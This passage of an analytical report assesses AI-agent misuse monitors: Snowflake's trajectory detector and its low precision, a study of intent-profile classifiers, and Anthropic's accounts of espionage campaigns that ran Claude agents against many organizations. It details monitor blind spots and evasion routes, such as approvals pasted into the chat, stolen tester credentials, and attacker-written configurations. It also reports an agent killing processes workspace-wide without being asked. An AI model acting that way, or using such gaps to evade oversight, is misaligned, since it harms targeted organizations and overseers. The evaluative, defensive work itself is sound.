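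Staff time could cost much more than storage. Help Net Security wrote that the customer is now responsible for the alert queue. If the same company ran 20,000 agent sessions a day and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, its staff would have to review 20 false alerts a day. At half an hour per alert and $60 an hour, that would cost about $18,000 a month. A false-positive rate ten times lower would cut the cost to $1,800 a month, so a customer can't budget for the system without knowing the rate.

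Neither Anthropic's September announcement nor OpenAI's August preview gives a false-positive rate or a recall figure. Anthropic could soon estimate the precision of its Safety Cases, because customers report back on what they found. That estimate would depend on careful, honest answers, and some customers may call an embarrassing break-in authorized testing. Anthropic can't estimate recall from these reports, because they don't cover attacks that the scans miss. Customers could measure recall by staging intrusions from their own accounts against systems they own, spreading the work over several days, and recording how many intrusions produce a Safety Case and how long each case takes to arrive.

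## What reviewed alerts and reported intrusions show

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the share of its monitoring alerts that turn out to be real. Snowflake, a company that sells cloud data storage and analysis, has published this figure for agents used inside the company, and it is low. Anthropic has described real intrusions carried out with its models. Those accounts show what the monitors had to detect, but they cover only attackers who were caught.

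### Snowflake's review of 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake ran its trajectory detector on a fixed set of internal data and had reviewers examine 610 of the sessions the detector flagged. They looked at the original request, the agent's actions, the evidence of authorization and the outcome.

| Reviewers' verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
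| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorized engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

The confirmed precision is therefore about 3.4 percent, with 27 authorized sessions for every confirmed detection. If all 28 open cases proved real, precision would rise to 8 percent. If each session took half an hour to review, the reviewers would have spent about 305 hours to confirm 21 cases.

Low precision doesn't prove that the detector is bad, because the base-rate calculation predicts it when misuse is rare. Snowflake doesn't report how many sessions the detector screened, so readers can't tell how often it flags harmless ones. If the 610 sessions came from 10,000, the detector wrongly flagged nearly 6 percent of the harmless ones, but if they came from a million, it wrongly flagged about 0.06 percent. Recall is also unknown, because the review covered only sessions that the detector had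 flagged. Snowflake says that the results don't represent accuracy in production.

Snowflake designed this detector to find people misusing agents for cyber attacks, but the 21 confirmed cases also include agents that went beyond what their users had asked for. Some were blocked attempts, and others had real effects. Snowflake doesn't say how many cases were of each kind, so the precision for deliberate misuse could be well below 3.4 percent.

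Most of the false alarms came from defensive security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks, analysis of system logs and code optimization. An engineer who can't reach a database may have an agent try several accounts, list the machines on the network and read configuration files for connection details, all of which an intruder would also do. Snowflake found that neither the technique nor the model's stated confidence was a good substitute for context, so raising the confidence threshold would not have reliably removed the false alarms.

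### The two-stage design and the other version of the post

Software first removes access keys and user identities from the text. The detector then uses a cheap model to screen every trajectory and a reasoning model to examine the suspicious ones with added context, such as the user's role and the scope of any authorized test. Each model returns a decision, the supporting evidence, a short rationale and a confidence score.

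The system processes long sessions in overlapping pieces, then combines the findings into one result per session. It records a malformed or missing answer as a failure instead of treating the session as harmless. This guards against the silent error that Pramod and colleagues encountered when one of their monitors never returned a score.

A different version of Snowflake's post describes the cascade more fully but leaves out the 610 sessions. It reports two internal trials instead.

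| | Review of flagged sessions | Trial with security testers | Trial with engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Unknown number of sessions | About 6,000 sessions | About 12,000 trajectories |
| Flags or alerts | 610 sessions reviewed | No alerts after the second stage | 3 users flagged |
| Confirmed | 21 | None reported | 1 |

The two versions' figures aren't comparable, although the second version's look much better. One set counts sessions and the other counts users, and Snowflake doesn't explain how they relate. A sample of three users, one of them confirmed, is also too small to show an improvement. The 95 percent confidence interval for the confirmed share runs from about 1 to 91 percent, which includes the 3.4 percent from the larger review.

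None of the three users was an intruder. In the confirmed case, an agent had terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace. In the other two cases, the users were doing software development that resembled network scanning.

In the three-week trial with security testers, the first stage found risky activity from every tester, and the second raised no alerts after considering their authorized scope. This is encouraging evidence that context can suppress false alarms, but much weaker evidence that the detector would catch an attacker, because a second stage that cleared everybody would have produced the same result. Snowflake could test detection by rerunning the same sessions without the authorization, or with some of the targets moved outside the permitted scope.

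Snowflake also had three reasoning models review every trace, including those the detector had cleared, and sent their disagreements to people. Such a review could help estimate recall, although people would never see an attack that all three models missed. The post gives no results from this review.

The detector now processes about 18,000 internal trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2 percent of them, or at most 36. A security team can manage that many, but the flag rate doesn't show how many are real intrusions. The first version also mentions "98.2% accuracy" for fast decision models, without describing the test or how common harmful runs were in it.

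Snowflake plans to sell the detector as part of its Cortex AI Gateway and helped OpenAI design Private Safety Processing, so it has a commercial reason to present the results well. That makes the unfavourable 3.4 percent figure more credible than the favourable ones. No outside group has published a check of any of these figures.

### Evidence of authorization

A company that monitors its own agents can check which employees are penetration testers, which systems it owns and which tests it has approved. An AI provider usually has to take these facts on trust. Snowflake plans to give the detector information about ownership, authorization, requested scope and effect before it escalates a case.

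Suppose a company approves a test of its staging servers from Monday to Friday and names two employees who may carry it out. On Wednesday, one of them has an agent scan a staging server and try a password it finds there. The monitor can match the person, date and target to the approval, which is good reason not to raise an alert. If the agent tries the same password on the payroll server on Thursday, the target is outside the approved scope, even though the technique is the same.

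The approval has to come from a record that the user can't edit. An approval pasted into the conversation is only another claim by the user, like the ones GTG-1002 made. The monitor must also check each action against the approval. If it instead exempts everyone with a security role, anyone who steals a tester's credentials is exempt too.

Technical permission is weaker evidence of authorization than approval for a specific job. The agent that stopped a process for a whole workspace evidently had enough access, but its user had not asked it to do that. A monitor therefore needs information about the task as well as the access rights.

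An AI provider can use some of the same evidence. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic now routes higher-risk dual-use work through its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic could also ask customers for the target list of each engagement.

### Giving a monitor the agent's purpose

A monitor may have the relevant context and still fail to use it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 887 interactions written for 35 invented agents. Each agent had a company policy, a role description and a configuration listing its instructions and tools.

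A language model had to sort each interaction into one of four classes. Benign requests fit the agent's job. Out-of-scope requests are innocent but fall outside that job. Abusive requests are deliberate attempts to use the agent for something else, without attacking anything. Malicious interactions have an explicit attack goal, such as unauthorized access.

The Microsoft researchers ran the same classifier on the interaction alone, on the interaction with the raw policies and configuration, and on the interaction with an intent profile. A second model had extracted this profile from the policies and configuration. The profile set out the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data limits and prohibited behaviour.

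| Context given to the classifier | Macro-F1 | F1, out-of-scope | F1, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 2% | 41% |
| Raw policies and configuration | 45% | 8% | 50% |
| Extracted intent profile | 79% | 76% | 72% |

The raw documents added only two percentage points to macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the four classes, while the profile added another 34 (95 percent confidence interval 29.5 to 39). With the raw documents, the classifier labelled most out-of-scope requests as benign. Similarly, Azarafrooz found that a model did better with selected fragments of long attack records than with the full text.

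The size of the gain may be specific to this benchmark. MAI-Thinking-1, which extracted the profiles, had also filtered the generated samples for quality, partly by how well they fitted the agent's intent. The benchmark may therefore favour that model's interpretation of an agent's intent. However, people who checked 100 of the accepted samples agreed with 98 of the labels.

These tasks differ greatly from real intrusions. Models wrote the interactions, the malicious ones used known families of prompt attack, and none followed a break-in from scanning to data theft. The researchers also tested completed trajectories from AgentDojo, the benchmark that tests office agents under prompt injection. Using the profile instead of the raw configuration raised the AUC from 0.897 to 0.949. AlignmentCheck, which judges the agent's actions against the user's request, scored 0.909.

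The profile-based monitor did less well at the fixed threshold the researchers reported, with a precision of 76 percent compared with 96 percent for AlignmentCheck. Recall was similar. Based on these figures, the profile-based monitor flagged about 9 percent of the runs in which no attack succeeded, and AlignmentCheck flagged about 1 percent. Only 97 of the roughly 10,500 runs contained no attack at all, so the test can't establish a false-positive rate for ordinary work.

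Copty and colleagues assume that the policies and configuration are authentic. This is reasonable when a company monitors agents it has set up for its own staff, but it fails when the customer who writes the configuration is the attacker. A profile extracted from GTG-1002's instructions would probably have described a defensive security agent, and scanning and password testing would have fit that purpose. General coding agents pose another difficulty because their legitimate purpose covers nearly any technical task.

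### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic says it detected GTG-1002 because of the group's sustained activity, but doesn't say whether a classifier, an account summary or an investigator flagged it first. SANS Institute, a security training organization, reported after a congressional hearing that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. SANS also repeated Anthropic's original figure of thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic had corrected a day after publishing its report. The corrected figure is thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

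Two weeks is long compared with the pace of the attack. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude needed one to four hours to find a weakness, exploit it and explore the internal services. In another, it needed two to six hours to log in to a database, copy the contents and sort them. The human operators spent no more than 20 minutes on either. The group could have finished its first thefts long before detection, and it got into major technology companies and government agencies. The bans may have protected some of the other targets, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those attacks had already failed.

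The group's software, not Claude, kept track of the whole attack, decided when to move from one stage to the next and combined results from separate sessions. Claude wrote files that listed the services it had found, the credentials it had collected and its progress. These files let operators resume the attack after several days or hand it to someone else. A context reset therefore did little to disrupt the attack.

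Those files could also help a monitor. If an agent reads its notes at the start of a new session, the stolen credentials and the list of targets appear in the new context, where even a monitor with no memory of its own can see them. The context of a sub-agent that receives one address and one instruction reveals much less. The session that coordinates the others may be the best one to monitor, provided it runs on the provider's model.

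Anthropic found two further signs of an automated operation in the usage data. Claude handled requests faster than a person could have made them, and it took in far more data than it wrote. A monitor could measure both without reading the text, but a legitimate company that uses agents to analyse logs would show much the same pattern.

After the campaign, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers, began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early, and worked on ways to investigate attacks spread across many accounts. By June 2026, Guru and colleagues reported that the company was extending its classifiers and probes to the techniques most common among high-risk actors, and developing signals to detect agents that carry out many steps on their own. Anthropic has not published a test of whether these changes would have caught GTG-1002 sooner.

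### Criticism of the November report

Security researchers objected that they couldn't check Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise that defenders could use to search their networks. He added that existing tools could detect the techniques. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and other partners.

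Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but asked how often people had intervened and which tasks AI had sped up. Klein partly answered these questions when he told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had done it. He estimated that without AI the same work would have taken a team of about ten.

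The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected harsher reactions. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. A security specialist known as djnn complained that the report didn't identify the tools or the stolen information and that little in it was verifiable.

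LeCun's accusation is about Anthropic's motives and doesn't show that any part of the account is false. The complaint about verification matters more for judging monitors, because private sharing may help potential victims but doesn't let the public confirm when the attack began, which signal led to its detection or how much Anthropic missed.

### The operation against about 50 organizations

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report addresses some of this criticism by including indicators of compromise for several operations. However, it includes none in its account of GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who targeted roughly 50 organizations. Anthropic believes they probably lived in Changsha, and identified two of them as university students.

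Before Anthropic banned its accounts, the group took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company. It also reached a retailer's production systems and showed that it could change them, and it obtained names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Meanwhile, it ran a research program to find unknown flaws in security products, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

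A lead agent divided scanning and the work that followed break-ins among many sub-agents running in parallel. The operators saved target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each attack and standing instructions, so a new session could continue where the last one stopped. Other workflows for malware, reconnaissance and intelligence collection ran alongside the intrusions and shared tools and infrastructure.

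Anthropic doesn't say how it discovered the group, which monitor, if any, first flagged it, or how long the group had been active. It says only that it banned the accounts and added monitoring to detect related activity. Help Net Security cited the case when explaining why Enterprise Frontier Safeguards looks for patterns across requests, but that doesn't show that such monitoring found the group.

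An outside tip can also start an investigation. In the same September report, Anthropic credits the research group INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner with the tip that exposed a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic. A published case therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the company's monitors detected the activity.

Other intrusions in the report give a better idea of timing. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. They used one victim's stolen AI key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. This shows how long misuse could continue on a single key, but the three weeks may include time Anthropic spent investigating, so they don't measure how long a monitor took to raise a flag.

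### Why published cases cannot give a detection rate

Case reports can't be used to calculate a detection rate because they don't show how many attacks the company missed. If Anthropic found 20 serious intrusions in a year, it could have caught 80 percent of a total of 25 or 2 percent of a total of 1,000, and the published accounts would look the same.

The cases are also not representative of the attacks that Anthropic did find. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel. Guru and colleagues studied 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned, chosen because investigators had enough detail to classify the techniques. An account that a monitor stops at its first suspicious request leaves little to classify, so the sample probably contains too few attacks that were caught quickly. It also contains none that Anthropic missed entirely.

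Selection also affects trends. Guru and colleagues rated 33 percent of those accounts medium-risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56 percent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If investigators get better at recognizing long, complex operations, these will make up more of the sample even if attackers haven't changed.

Anthropic also reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. The models' stronger safeguards may have kept attackers away, as the company suggests. Attackers may also have had less access to these models or less time to use them, or Anthropic may have missed their activity.

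Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a related doubt about GTG-1002. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group had little reason to use a closely watched American model unless it wanted to be seen. Her theory is speculative, but if it is right, the case is weak evidence of how well Anthropic detects groups that try to hide.

Investigators who start from victims' networks could independently check what share of intrusions Anthropic detects. According to The Stack, the security firm Volexity inferred from the tempo of one group's campaigns and some nonsensical decisions that the group was using language models. If such firms identified ten intrusions carried out with Claude, without help from Anthropic, and Anthropic had already banned the accounts behind six of them, that would suggest a detection rate of about 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 31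 to 83 percent. The estimate would be too high if careless attackers were easier for both the firms and Anthropic to find.
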